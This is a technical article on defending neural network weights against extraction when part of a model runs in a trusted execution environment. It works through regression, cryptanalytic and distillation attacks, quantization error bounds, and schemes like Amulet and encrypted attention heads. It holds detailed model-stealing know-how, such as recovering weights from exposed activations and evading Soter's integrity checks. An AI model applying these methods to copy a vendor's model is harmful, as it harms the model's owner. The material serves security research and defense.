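# Output rounding, noise, label-only responses and rate limits as defenses against neural network weight reconstruction

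## What a shielded block reveals at its boundary

Output rounding, added noise, label-only responses and rate limits are meant to keep a neural network's weights secret by restricting what the network returns. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and for a large model they can cost millions of dollars to produce. Someone who can give a network inputs and read its precise outputs can often calculate the weights from them, or train a copy that does nearly the same job. The defenses aim to make the outputs useless for this while keeping them useful to everyone else.

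The problem is worst when a model runs on hardware its vendor does not control, such as a customer's phone or laptop. The vendor can place secret weights in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the device's owner cannot read. Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX and TDX are common examples. A whole model often does not fit in the enclave or runs too slowly there, so engineers put only some of the layers inside it, called the shielded block, and run the rest on the ordinary processor. The intermediate values that cross the boundary in either direction are the exposed activations, and the owner can record all of them.

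### Why engineers split models

The enclave on phones and older laptops is too small to hold a whole language model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 MB of protected memory for TrustZone and about 128 MB for the first version of SGX. A single weight matrix from one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, a fairly small language model, takes 112 MB. All the weights of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, take 7.5 GB even at 8 bits each. TrustZone can protect more memory on demand, but only in a few contiguous regions, which a busy phone has to clear first. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that allocating 8 GB contiguously on a development board took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

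The enclave is also slow, mostly because existing phones keep the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that does fast matrix arithmetic, outside it. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed 30.06 seconds of computation before the first word of its reply on the enclave's CPU, and 1.94 seconds on the NPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown from shielding a whole network at up to 50 times. Servers have more protected memory but a similar gap in speed. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a GPU generated text 10 to 27 times faster than a TDX enclave.

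Enclave isolation slows inference only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses below 10% for CPU enclaves and of 4 to 8% for the confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger H100 losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, for its two models. Data centers with H100s therefore have little reason to split a model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature GPU enclaves exist mainly on recent NVIDIA server chips, so phones and laptops don't have this option.

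The *TZ-LLM* prototype (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lends the NPU to TrustZone and loads the weights piece by piece while the computation runs. It ran whole small language models inside the enclave, where the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to arrive than it did outside. If phones adopt designs like this, the boundary will move to the model's own input and output, and the phone's owner will still be able to query the model and study its answers.

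Published designs shield different parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into five kinds. Some put the last layers in the enclave, some the first layers, some a random selection of middle layers, and some only the weights of largest magnitude. The fifth kind keeps only the nonlinear steps inside and runs the linear layers outside with obfuscated weights.

### What the owner can record and feed in

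The attacker is usually the device's owner and controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, main memory and GPU. Researchers mostly assume that the attacker knows the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) and that the enclave doesn't leak information through physical signals such as timing or power use. For every call into the enclave, the attacker has the input and output tensors (arrays of numbers), and each such pair is one query. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own position in the tensor, so a 500-token prompt can supply 500 queries to a layer that treats each position separately.

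Papers make different assumptions about what else the attacker may do. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an owner who runs the software as intended and records every tensor that crosses the boundary. This attacker sees only the activations that normal use produces. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allows any number of queries to the model with arbitrary inputs. The added power is limited if the shielded block sits deep in the network, because the attacker picks only the image or the prompt, and the earlier layers turn it into the tensor that reaches the enclave.

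An attacker can also skip the earlier layers and write the tensor directly. Saini and colleagues assume the attacker can modify all traffic between the enclave and the GPU. Their attack sends the enclave a vector of zeros, then a series of vectors that each contain a single 1. Some systems check for tampering by mixing test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to recognize the tests in one such system, Soter, compute those correctly and tamper with the rest. Unless the enclave can reliably check where its inputs came from, it is safest to assume that the attacker chooses them.

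### Recovering a linear layer by regression

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, so its output is y = Wx + b. An output neuron with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so an attacker must find d + 1 unknown numbers. Each recorded input-output pair gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and the attacker can solve for them with d + 1 pairs whose equations are independent.

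Suppose an attacker records three input-output pairs from a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂: (1, 1) gives 6, (2, 1) gives 9, and (1, 3) gives 2. Between the first and second pairs, only x₁ changes. It rises by 1 and the output rises by 3, so the first weight is 3. Between the first and third pairs, only x₂ changes. It rises by 2 and the output falls by 4, so the second weight is −2. Substituting both weights into the first pair gives 3 − 2 + b = 6, so the bias b is 5. The neuron therefore computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. The attacker can check this with a fourth input, (4, 2), which should give 13.

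The pairs must be independent. If the third input had been (3, 1), with output 12, the attacker would have learned nothing from it. The second coordinate would be 1 in every input, so the equations would fix only the sum of the second weight and the bias, which is 3. In general, the matrix whose rows are the inputs, each with a 1 appended, must have rank d + 1. An attacker who writes tensors directly can guarantee this by sending (0, 0), which returns the bias, 5, and then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which return 8 and 3. Subtracting the bias from those two outputs gives the two weights.

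Every neuron in a layer receives the same input, so the same queries work for all of them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,781,312 unknowns. Each query returns 4,096 numbers, so determining them all takes 4,097 queries. In a language model, a few pages of text provide that many queries.

The method dates from around the beginning of research on the subject. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied it to logistic regression, a model that passes w·x + β through a fixed S-shaped curve to produce a probability p. The attacker can undo the curve by computing ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. They tested the method on their own models on Amazon's prediction service and recovered an equivalent of one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

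Weights are harder to recover from real activations than from small whole numbers. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a cryptographic scheme related to the split model, in which the user receives the activations around each linear layer in a freshly shuffled order. To undo the shuffling, they needed nearly identical activations. Under their rules they could not inject any, which they say would make the attack "trivial", so they sent the same prompt repeatedly and relied on tiny rounding errors that differ from run to run. But nearly identical inputs make the recovered weights more sensitive to errors. If the inputs in the example above differed by 0.001 instead of 1 or 2, an error of 0.001 in one output could shift a weight by 1. Li and colleagues compensated by using 16 times as many queries as the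 target model's largest layer dimension. For the small language model Pythia-70m, that came to 32,768 queries, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar.

### Three families of attack

Regression, the first family, works on any block that is linear from end to end. That includes several linear layers in a row, since the product of their matrices is another matrix, and an attacker who recovers it can reproduce the block's behavior. When the outputs are coarse or noisy, the attacker collects more input-output pairs than there are unknowns and looks for the best fit instead of an exact solution. An activation function, a fixed nonlinear operation, between two shielded linear layers stops this simple form of the method.

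Cryptanalytic extraction works on blocks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the pieces meet where a neuron switches on or off. An input exactly at a neuron's switching point is called a critical point. The network's slope changes there, and the attacker measures this change in many directions to recover the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to a common scale factor and sign. After recovering the first layer, the attacker removes its effect and starts on the second. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters this way in under an hour, with roughly three million queries. They assumed a known architecture, freely chosen inputs and complete outputs in 64-bit arithmetic. Later attacks have relaxed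 the requirement for complete outputs, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes one that needs only labels.

Distillation can be used against any block or model. The attacker collects its replies and trains a copy, the surrogate, to imitate them. The attacker doesn't need to know the critical points or even the exact architecture, and can start from a public model, often the same one the vendor started from. However, the copy is less precise. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, argue that there are inherent limits to how closely a copy made by training can match the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the original training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the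 original on only 93.4% of inputs.

### What counts as success

"Stealing the model" can mean at least four things, and results in this field are hard to compare without knowing which one the experimenters measured.

Weight error is the most literal measure: the largest or average difference between the true weights and the recovered ones. However, different weights can define the same network. Jagielski and colleagues give the standard example, in which doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output either. The experimenter therefore matches the order and scale of the neurons before comparing weights. A single linear layer with exposed activations on both sides doesn't need this step, because the recorded tensors fix the order and scale, and the solution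 is the weight matrix itself.

Functional equivalence means that two networks give the same outputs, regardless of their weights. Carlini and colleagues use a version with two tolerances: networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of that set. Their copy of a 100,000-parameter network stayed within 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸) of the original on all inputs. They also found networks that matched their originals almost perfectly but whose weights they could not align with the originals' weights, so a large weight error does not prove that an attack failed.

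Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same label as the original, including inputs the original gets wrong. Because this share depends on which inputs are counted, Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on realistic test data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Jagielski and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ by constructing small networks that return zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. An attacker may need an enormous number of queries to find that region, yet a copy that always returns zero has nearly perfect fidelity.

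Task accuracy measures how often the copy is right, regardless of whether its answers match the original's. If the original and the copy are each right on 90% of inputs, they may agree on as few as 80%, since their mistakes need not coincide. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues reconstructed agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within a set margin of the original's, whatever the copy's weights are.

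A defense can therefore succeed on one measure and fail on another. An enclave that returns only labels withholds most of the data an attacker needs to recover the weights to many decimal places, but it still supplies labeled examples for training a working classifier. Conversely, the weights that Li and colleagues extracted from the language model GPT-2 were close to the originals, but the assembled copy performed poorly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. Fine-tuning for at most six minutes reduced it to 21.15. The appropriate measure depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants free use of the model needs accuracy, while someone planning to fool the original with doctored inputs needs fidelity.

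### The defenses

Six kinds of restriction recur in the literature:

- Rounding, or quantization, sends each number across the boundary with fewer digits.
- A perturbation is random noise that the enclave adds to an output and leaves there, so that the user receives it too.
- A mask is noise that the enclave adds before handing a computation to the outside processor and subtracts afterwards, so that the user's result is unchanged.
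- A label-only response gives the chosen class and withholds the logits, the raw scores behind the choice; milder versions release some of the scores.
- A rate limit caps how many queries a user can make, in total or in a given time.
- A redrawn boundary puts linear layers into the enclave together with the activation function between them, so that no linear layer has exposed activations on both sides.

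## Quantizing the activations of a shielded linear layer

Rounding is the easiest of these restrictions to implement, because the enclave does the same computation and returns fewer digits. It protects the weights only if the missing digits make the attacker's regression inaccurate, and for a single linear layer a short calculation gives the size of the resulting error.

This example uses a shielded linear layer with 4,096 inputs and weights of typical size 1/64. It assumes that the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each output is then a sum of 4,096 terms with variance 1/4,096 each, so it also has variance 1. The enclave clips every output to the range from −8 to 8, divides that range into equal steps, and reports which step the output fell in, using 8, 4 or 1 bits. The attacker knows the inputs and the step boundaries. The calculation omits the bias, which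 would add one unknown to the 4,096 weights and hardly change the result.

### Rounding as noise in a regression

Rounding to steps of width Δ changes an output by at most Δ/2. If the error is uniformly distributed between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, its variance is Δ²/12 and its standard deviation σ is Δ/√12. At 8 bits, 256 steps cover a range of 16, so Δ is 1/16 and σ is 0.018. At 4 bits, 16 steps cover the same range, so Δ is 1 and σ is 0.289.

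Now let the attacker record m queries. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the unknown weights of one neuron as w, and the rounding errors as e. The recorded outputs are y = Xw + e. The least-squares estimate, the one with the smallest total squared mismatch, is ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Substituting for y gives

ŵ − w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe.

If the errors are unrelated to the inputs and to each other, the variances of the weight errors are the diagonal entries of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. With many independent inputs of variance 1, XᵀX is close to m times the identity matrix, which puts the error per weight near σ/√m. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs there is an exact average, and with d inputs it gives

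error per weight = σ/√(m − d − 1).

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the squared error, summed over all d weights, as σ²d/(m − d − 1) for Gaussian inputs. Subtracting d + 1 matters when the attacker has barely more queries than unknowns, because the equations then only just determine the weights, and small errors in the outputs become large errors in the solution.

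Rounding is deterministic, though, so repeating a query teaches the attacker nothing, whereas fresh random noise would average out. The rounding error also depends on the output, and therefore on the input, a dependence the derivation ignored. *The Generalized Lasso for Sub-gaussian Measurements with Dithered Quantization* (Thrampoulidis and Rawat, 2018) avoids this problem by adding dither, a small random amount, before rounding. It proves that the recovery error then shrinks in proportion to Δ/√m, as if the rounding error were independent noise.

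Without dither, the approximation is still very good in this example. For Gaussian outputs with variance 1, even steps of width 1 change the scale of the estimated weights by less than one part in a hundred million. The approximation fails at 2 bits, where the steps have width 4, because nearly every output lands in one of the two middle steps and the reply gives little more than the output's sign.

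### The error at 8 and 4 bits

The table gives the typical error in a recovered weight as a percentage of a typical weight, which is 1/64. The bottom row covers only the direction of a neuron's weights, and its separate derivation appears below.

| Output width | Step size | Rounding error σ | Weight error, 8,192 queries | Weight error, 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1/16 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.12% |
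| 4 bits | 1 | 0.289 | 29% | 1.9% |
| 1 bit (sign) | – | – | 76% | 4.8% |

The first entry comes from dividing 0.018 by √4,095 (about 64), which gives an error of 0.00028 in a weight of about 0.0156. Each bit the enclave drops doubles σ, so the attacker needs about four times as many queries to reach the same error. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore requires about 256 times as many queries. In a language model, each token is a query, so 2,000 prompts of 500 tokens provide a million queries.

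A weight error of 29% may not stop an attacker who only wants a working copy of the layer, because the copy's outputs are more accurate than that figure would lead one to expect. On a new input of the same kind, the errors in the 4,096 weights produce a typical output error of σ√(d/(m − d − 1)). With 8,192 queries the square root is almost exactly 1, so the copy's output error is about as large as the rounding error. This is true for any step size at which the noise approximation holds. With a million queries, the copy's error is about a sixteenth of the rounding error.

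Rounding has a serious weakness as a defense. If it is fine enough not to bother honest users, an attacker can still make a good enough copy of the layer from 8,192 queries. Coarser rounding hurts the users and the attacker equally.

Choosing a better rounding grid doesn't separate users' accuracy from the attacker's either. *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2015) shows that the Lloyd–Max quantizer gives the smallest estimation error for the Lasso, a form of least squares that exploits known structure in the unknowns. Engineers already use this grid because it minimizes the average squared rounding error for a given number of levels. A grid chosen to serve users well is therefore also the best one for the attacker's regression.

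The attacker can also do better than the results in the table. Least squares does not use the fact that the true output lies within half a step of the reported one. An attacker who writes tensors directly can also choose the inputs instead of using random ones. Setting one input to 256 and the others to 0 returns 256 times a single weight, or about 4 for a typical weight. At 8 bits, the resulting error in the weight is 0.018/256, which is 0.45% of a typical weight, and covering all the inputs takes 4,096 queries. Weights above 1/32 would hit the clipping limit, so the attacker would repeat those queries with a smaller input. The enclave can block this attack by limiting the size of the inputs it accepts.

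### When only the sign leaves

With 1-bit outputs, the enclave returns only the sign of each output. A neuron that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ and one that computes 6x₁ − 4x₂ always give the same sign, so an attacker can't tell them apart with any number of queries. Queries can still reveal the direction of a neuron's weight vector (its row of the matrix), but not its length.

Each Gaussian input has a part along the row's direction u and a part at right angles to it. The reply depends only on the part along u. If the attacker multiplies each input by the sign it produced and averages the results, the parts at right angles cancel. The parts along u all become positive and average to √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the overall average points along u.

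Least squares does the same job more efficiently. *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (2015) explains why it works on such crude data: nonlinear outputs behave like linear ones that have been rescaled and had noise added. For signs, Thrampoulidis and Rawat give the scale as √(2/π) and the noise variance as 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. Dividing the noise's standard deviation, 0.603, by the scale, 0.798, gives 0.76, which replaces σ in the formula. After a million queries, once the attacker sets the row to its correct length, the error is 4.8% of a typical weight and the recovered direction is less than 3 degrees off.

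The attacker may not need the lengths of the weight rows, which the signs hide. The processor outside the enclave receives only signs, so a copy whose rows have the right directions can replace the shielded layer, whatever their lengths. If the layer has a bias, the attacker needs each row and its bias only up to a common positive factor, and signs are enough to recover them to that extent, given suitable inputs.

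Randomizing the signs can weaken the defense. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) shows that comparing each output with a random threshold, instead of with zero, reveals the length of the unknown vector as well as its direction. Thrampoulidis and Rawat recovered both from dithered signs, which are taken after adding a random amount to each output. They used only the range of those amounts, not the individual values, and their error was larger than the error with full-precision outputs by a logarithmic factor.

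A sign-only reply yields at most one bit per neuron, so an attacker who needs 8 bits of unknown information about each of a neuron's 4,096 weights must make at least 32,768 queries. That is eight times the number needed with exact outputs, but a language model would send the layer that many queries in 66 prompts of 500 tokens.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Real activations are correlated, so they vary less in some directions than in others. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1 in some direction, the weight error in that direction is 100 times larger, and the 0.12% in the table becomes 12%. If the inputs don't vary in that direction at all, the component of the weights along it can't be estimated, as Mourtada points out.

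This is an obstacle for an attacker who wants the exact weights, but it matters much less to one who wants a working copy, because directions in which the inputs hardly vary also hardly affect the output. With Gaussian inputs, the copy's output error on inputs of the same kind is σ√(d/(m − d − 1)) however strong the correlations are. The error can be larger if the attacker later uses the copy on unfamiliar inputs. Mourtada also shows that Gaussian inputs are nearly the easiest case for regression, and that regression is harder when a few samples influence the fit much more than the rest.

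Clipping causes a different kind of error, but it almost never happens in the worked example because the limit is eight standard deviations out. A designer could use the available bits better by clipping at two standard deviations, but this would clip about 4.6% of outputs. For Gaussian inputs, the regression would then recover each row with the right direction but about 4.6% too short. The attacker can correct the length by comparing the copy's predictions with the unclipped replies.

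Large outlier activations, however, require a wider range, which makes the steps coarser when the number of bits is fixed. The ratio of σ to the typical output is then higher than in the example, which is worse for both the user and the attacker.

The guarantee for signs depends most heavily on the inputs. If every input is either +1 or −1, a neuron that computes x₁ and one that computes x₁ + 0.5x₂ always agree in sign, because the second term is always smaller in magnitude than the first. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) identifies this failure for simple discrete inputs and notes that more measurements can't fix it. The counterexamples in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012) involve unknown vectors with very few nonzero entries. A row with 4,096 weights of similar size is far from that case, so the defender shouldn't count on this failure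 for protection.

All this matters most to an attacker who can only type prompts, because one who can write the tensors at the boundary can send Gaussian inputs that satisfy the assumptions.

### Rounded confidence scores in 2016

Rounding as a defense is about as old as the regression attack. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it in 2016, commercial services already rounded to some extent. BigML reported confidence scores to 5 decimal places, and Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several classes, and rounded the class probabilities to between 2 and 5 decimals before running their equation-solving attack.

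Rounding to 4 or 5 decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to 3 or 2 decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than the ones the team could train from labels alone. Two decimals allow 101 different values, or a little under 7 bits, so the result fits the calculation above, in which regression still works well after a modest loss of precision.

An attacker who sees a probability p first converts it back to a raw score with ln(p/(1 − p)), which magnifies the rounding error when p is close to 0 or 1. If probabilities are rounded to two decimals, a reported 0.50 fixes the raw score to within 0.02, a reported 0.99 allows anything from about 4.2 to 5.3, and a reported 1.00 gives only a lower limit. Rounding therefore hides much more about confident answers than about uncertain ones, and an attacker can respond by looking for inputs on which the model is unsure.

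### What coarse activations cost the user

Engineers quantize networks mainly to save memory and time, so there is plenty of evidence on how quantization affects accuracy. Many experiments quantize weights and activations together, however, so the effect of quantizing activations has to be separated out. In the usual notation, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Only the activation bit width applies to the values that cross the shield's boundary.

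Coarsely quantized weights offer no comparable protection and can even help the attacker. Suppose the vendor stores the weights on a grid with a spacing of 1/128. After 8,192 queries with 8-bit outputs, the attacker's estimate of a weight is off by about 0.0003, a small fraction of that spacing. An attacker who knows the grid can round the estimate to the nearest allowed value and recover the weight exactly.

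*ResCom* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement of the effect of activation width, because it kept the weights of Llama-3-8B at 4 bits and changed only the activations. The table lists its perplexities (lower is better) beside the attacker's error in the worked example.

| Activation width | Perplexity of Llama-3-8B | Increase over 16 bits | Weight error in the worked example, 1,000,000 queries |
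|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.499 | – | 0.0005% |
| 8 bits | 6.503 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 6 bits | 6.552 | 0.8% | 0.46% |
| 4 bits | 7.708 | 18.6% | 1.9% |

Quantizing activations to 8 bits barely degrades this model, and 6 bits degrades it only slightly more, but 4 bits degrades it substantially. On the five other models that Yang and colleagues measured at both widths, going from 8 to 4 bits raised perplexity by between 4.8% (Mistral-7B) and 19.7% (the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2). *APEX4* (2026) reports a similar increase, 0.20 to 1.06 points, for its 4-bit activations compared with methods that use 8-bit ones.

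Perplexity can understate the damage to harder tasks. With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3-8B solved 23.96% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, down from 47.69% at full precision. Quantizing the weights caused part of that loss. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Eight-bit weights and activations did little harm, but 4-bit ones cut accuracy by more than 10% on code and math-heavy tests.

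Yang and colleagues recovered some of the loss, lowering the 4-bit perplexity to 7.147 and raising the GSM8K score to 36.16%. Their correction uses the rounding residual, which is the difference between the exact activation and the rounded one. This does not help a defender whose next layer runs outside the enclave, because the enclave would have to send out a summary of the digits it had just removed, and the attacker could read that summary.

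Very large models lose little accuracy at 4 bits with better number formats. In *Replay the Curvature*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3.5-397B to a format that gives each block of 16 values its own scale. With 4-bit weights and activations, the model kept 99.35% of its original score on 15,461 questions from seven benchmarks. With only the weights at 4 bits, the best setting kept 100.07%. Llama-3.3-70B kept 100.84% with both at 4 bits. Ding and colleagues caution that single runs can't reliably detect gains as small as 0.07%, so the safest reading is that quantization lowered scores by about 1% or less. The format takes about 4.5 bits per value, including the shared scales. Its steps are finer in blocks that hold only small numbers, which also reduces the rounding error in the attacker's equations.

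*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) reports that quantizing weights and activations to only 1 or 2 bits raises the perplexity of Llama-2-7B to around 100,000, which makes the model useless. At 3 to 8 bits in the same experiments, extra bits for activations helped more than extra bits for weights.

Most of these experiments round the inputs to linear layers throughout the network, whereas a defender using an enclave would round only the outputs of the shielded layer, so the loss of accuracy should usually be smaller than the published figures. Rounding the inputs on the attacker's side would protect nothing, since the attacker could record the rounded inputs and use them in the regression.

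No published study appears to measure accuracy and resistance to extraction together while varying the precision of the values leaving an enclave. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares enclave designs by which layers they shield, and assumes that the finished model returns only labels. The nearest work is *DivQAT* (2025), which trains quantized image classifiers to resist copying, but its attacker queries a complete model through an online service and never sees a layer's activations. *DivQAT* also dismisses truncated probability scores as ineffective against the best attackers. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that lower output precision alone doesn't generally stop cryptanalytic attacks on ReLU networks. The 4-bit figures for a shielded linear layer therefore come from the regression formula, and nobody has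 checked them against a real model's correlated activations.

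## Shielding the activation function together with its linear layers

Rounding leaves the attacker with linear equations that are slightly wrong. If the enclave holds an activation function and the linear layer after it, the equations become nonlinear. An activation function at the edge of the shielded block protects almost nothing, so the linear layer after it has to be shielded too.

### Three places to cut the same network

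Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- First linear layer: h₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 and h₂ = x₁ + 4x₂ − 6
- Activation function: a₁ = ReLU(h₁) and a₂ = ReLU(h₂)
- Second linear layer: y₁ = 2a₁ − a₂ + 1 and y₂ = a₁ + 3a₂

The first neuron is the one from the earlier regression example. The enclave can hand over its results after any of these steps.

| Last step inside the enclave | What the attacker sees | Attack that applies |
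|---|---|---|
| First linear layer | h₁ and h₂ | Regression |
| Activation function | a₁ and a₂ | Undo the function, then regression |
| Second linear layer | y₁ and y₂ | Search for critical points, or train a copy |

With the cut after the first linear layer, three independent queries give all six weights and biases.

With the cut after the activation function, the attacker first works backward to h. Many activation functions are invertible. The attacker can undo the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression, with a logarithm. A leaky ReLU shrinks negative values by a fixed factor, so the attacker can undo it by dividing the negative values by that factor.

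ReLU isn't invertible, but it leaves positive values unchanged. The earlier queries (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) gave 6, 9 and 2 for the first neuron, so the attacker solves the same equations as before. For the second neuron, the same queries give −1, 0 and 7. ReLU outputs 0 for the first two, so only the third is usable, and the attacker needs two more queries, such as (2, 3) and (1, 2). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, each positive on a random half of the inputs, the attacker needs about 8,500 queries instead of 4,097. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models, allows the same attack because each positive output comes from exactly one input value.

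When the cut comes after the second linear layer, regression no longer finds the weights. On inputs where both neurons are on, the first output is 5x₁ − 8x₂ + 17. The coefficient 5 is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, which combines weights from both layers, and no number of queries from that region can separate them.

### Amulet's masked activation functions

Mao and colleagues designed Amulet in response to the weakness of the second cut. They argue that an attacker who sees an activation function's outputs can infer its inputs and then solve for the weights and biases of the preceding layer. They support this with the algebra above and a reference to Carlini and colleagues, but their own experiments measure speed, accuracy and storage.

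Their remedy leaves the activation functions outside the enclave. The enclave disguises each weight matrix by multiplying it on both sides by secret random matrices, and the GPU applies the disguised weights to similarly disguised data. This works for linear layers, but ReLU acts on each number separately, so applying it after numbers are mixed can give a different result from applying it before. For example, 3 and −5 add up to −2, which ReLU turns into 0, but applying ReLU before adding gives 3.

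Before each activation function, Amulet therefore converts the mixture into a shuffle. It expands every value into several copies, each multiplied by a random factor, and scrambles their order. For ReLU the factors are positive, so they pass through the function unchanged. GELU lacks this property, so one copy keeps a factor of 1, and Amulet picks out that copy afterwards. Amulet then converts the data back into the random mixture for the next linear layer. The enclave handles only the network's input and final output, from which it returns a label.

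Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the data visible to the GPU contains no information about the weights or the intermediate values. This claim looks too strong for the ReLU step, because multiplying by positive factors preserves signs, so an attacker can count what share of a layer's neurons are active. That count is far from enough to recover the weights, but Li and colleagues' attack on shuffled activations is a reason to examine this step closely.

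On a laptop with a first-generation SGX enclave, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. The labels stayed the same on all twelve models. Storage grew unevenly because a ReLU step has no weights but needs five extra matrices under Amulet. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, went from 43 to 56 MB, while the much deeper ResNet-152 went from 223 to 677 MB. The enclave also has to prepare fresh masks for every inference, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for the small version of GPT-2, although a device can do this while idle.

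### An encrypted attention head in ConcreteML

A block can be easy to copy even if it has a nonlinear step between its linear layers. In *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, Folkerts and Tsoutsos attacked a hybrid version of GPT-2 in ConcreteML, an open-source library for computing on encrypted data. The user runs most of the model locally and sends encrypted activations to a server, which applies one attention head (the part of a layer that combines information from different token positions) without decrypting them. Encryption hides the user's data from the server but doesn't protect the server's weights from the user, who holds the key and sees everything that enters and leaves the head. A phone owner likewise sees the inputs and outputs of a shielded block.

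The head has three weight matrices of 768 by 64, or 147,456 weights. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what it draws. Folkerts and Tsoutsos sent random integer inputs, recorded the outputs, and trained a copy with the same structure to match them. The mean squared error of the copy's outputs was 0.0020 with 1,000 queries and fell to 0.0018 with larger sets of up to 50,000. They attribute the remaining error to the encrypted version's integer arithmetic.

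Each query supplied 512 equations, which helps explain the small number of queries. A query covered 8 token positions and returned 64 numbers for each, so 1,000 queries supplied 512,000 numbers, more than three for every unknown weight.

These errors are in the outputs, so the result is better described as approximate functional equivalence than as weight recovery, the description Folkerts and Tsoutsos use. The query and key matrices affect the outputs only through their product, so many different pairs give exactly the same head, and no attack based on outputs can determine which pair the server has. A thief needs only approximate functional equivalence to run the model without the server.

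The value matrix is even easier to recover. If an attacker puts the same vector in all 8 positions, how much each position draws on the others doesn't affect the output. The output is that vector multiplied by the value matrix, so the attacker can again use plain regression.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend encrypting several consecutive layers. The library would need an efficient encrypted version of layer normalization, the rescaling step between layers, to do this. They doubt that the server could screen out suspicious queries instead, since it would have to recognize abnormal activations in the middle of a network while they are encrypted.

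### Critical points and whole output vectors

For a ReLU block that ends in a linear layer, the attacker turns to critical points. In the small network, (1, 4) is one for the first neuron, since 3 − 8 + 5 = 0. The second neuron is on at that point. The slopes on either side are:

| Output | First neuron on | First neuron off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (5, −8) | (−1, −4) | (6, −4) |
| y₂ | (6, 10) | (3, 12) | (3, −2) |

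Both differences are multiples of (3, −2), the neuron's incoming weights. The multipliers, 2 and 1, are its outgoing weights. The critical point also gives the bias, because 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 + b must equal 0. One crossing therefore gives the neuron's signature and the ratio of its outgoing weights. Only the sign, meaning which side is active, is still unknown.

Most earlier attacks used one output at a time, which suits a service that returns few numbers. A shielding boundary inside a network exposes the whole output vector. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses all of it by arranging the slope differences in a matrix with one row per output. In exact arithmetic, every row is a multiple of the same weight vector, so the matrix has rank one. With rounding errors, the attack uses the closest rank-one matrix, which combines the evidence from all the outputs.

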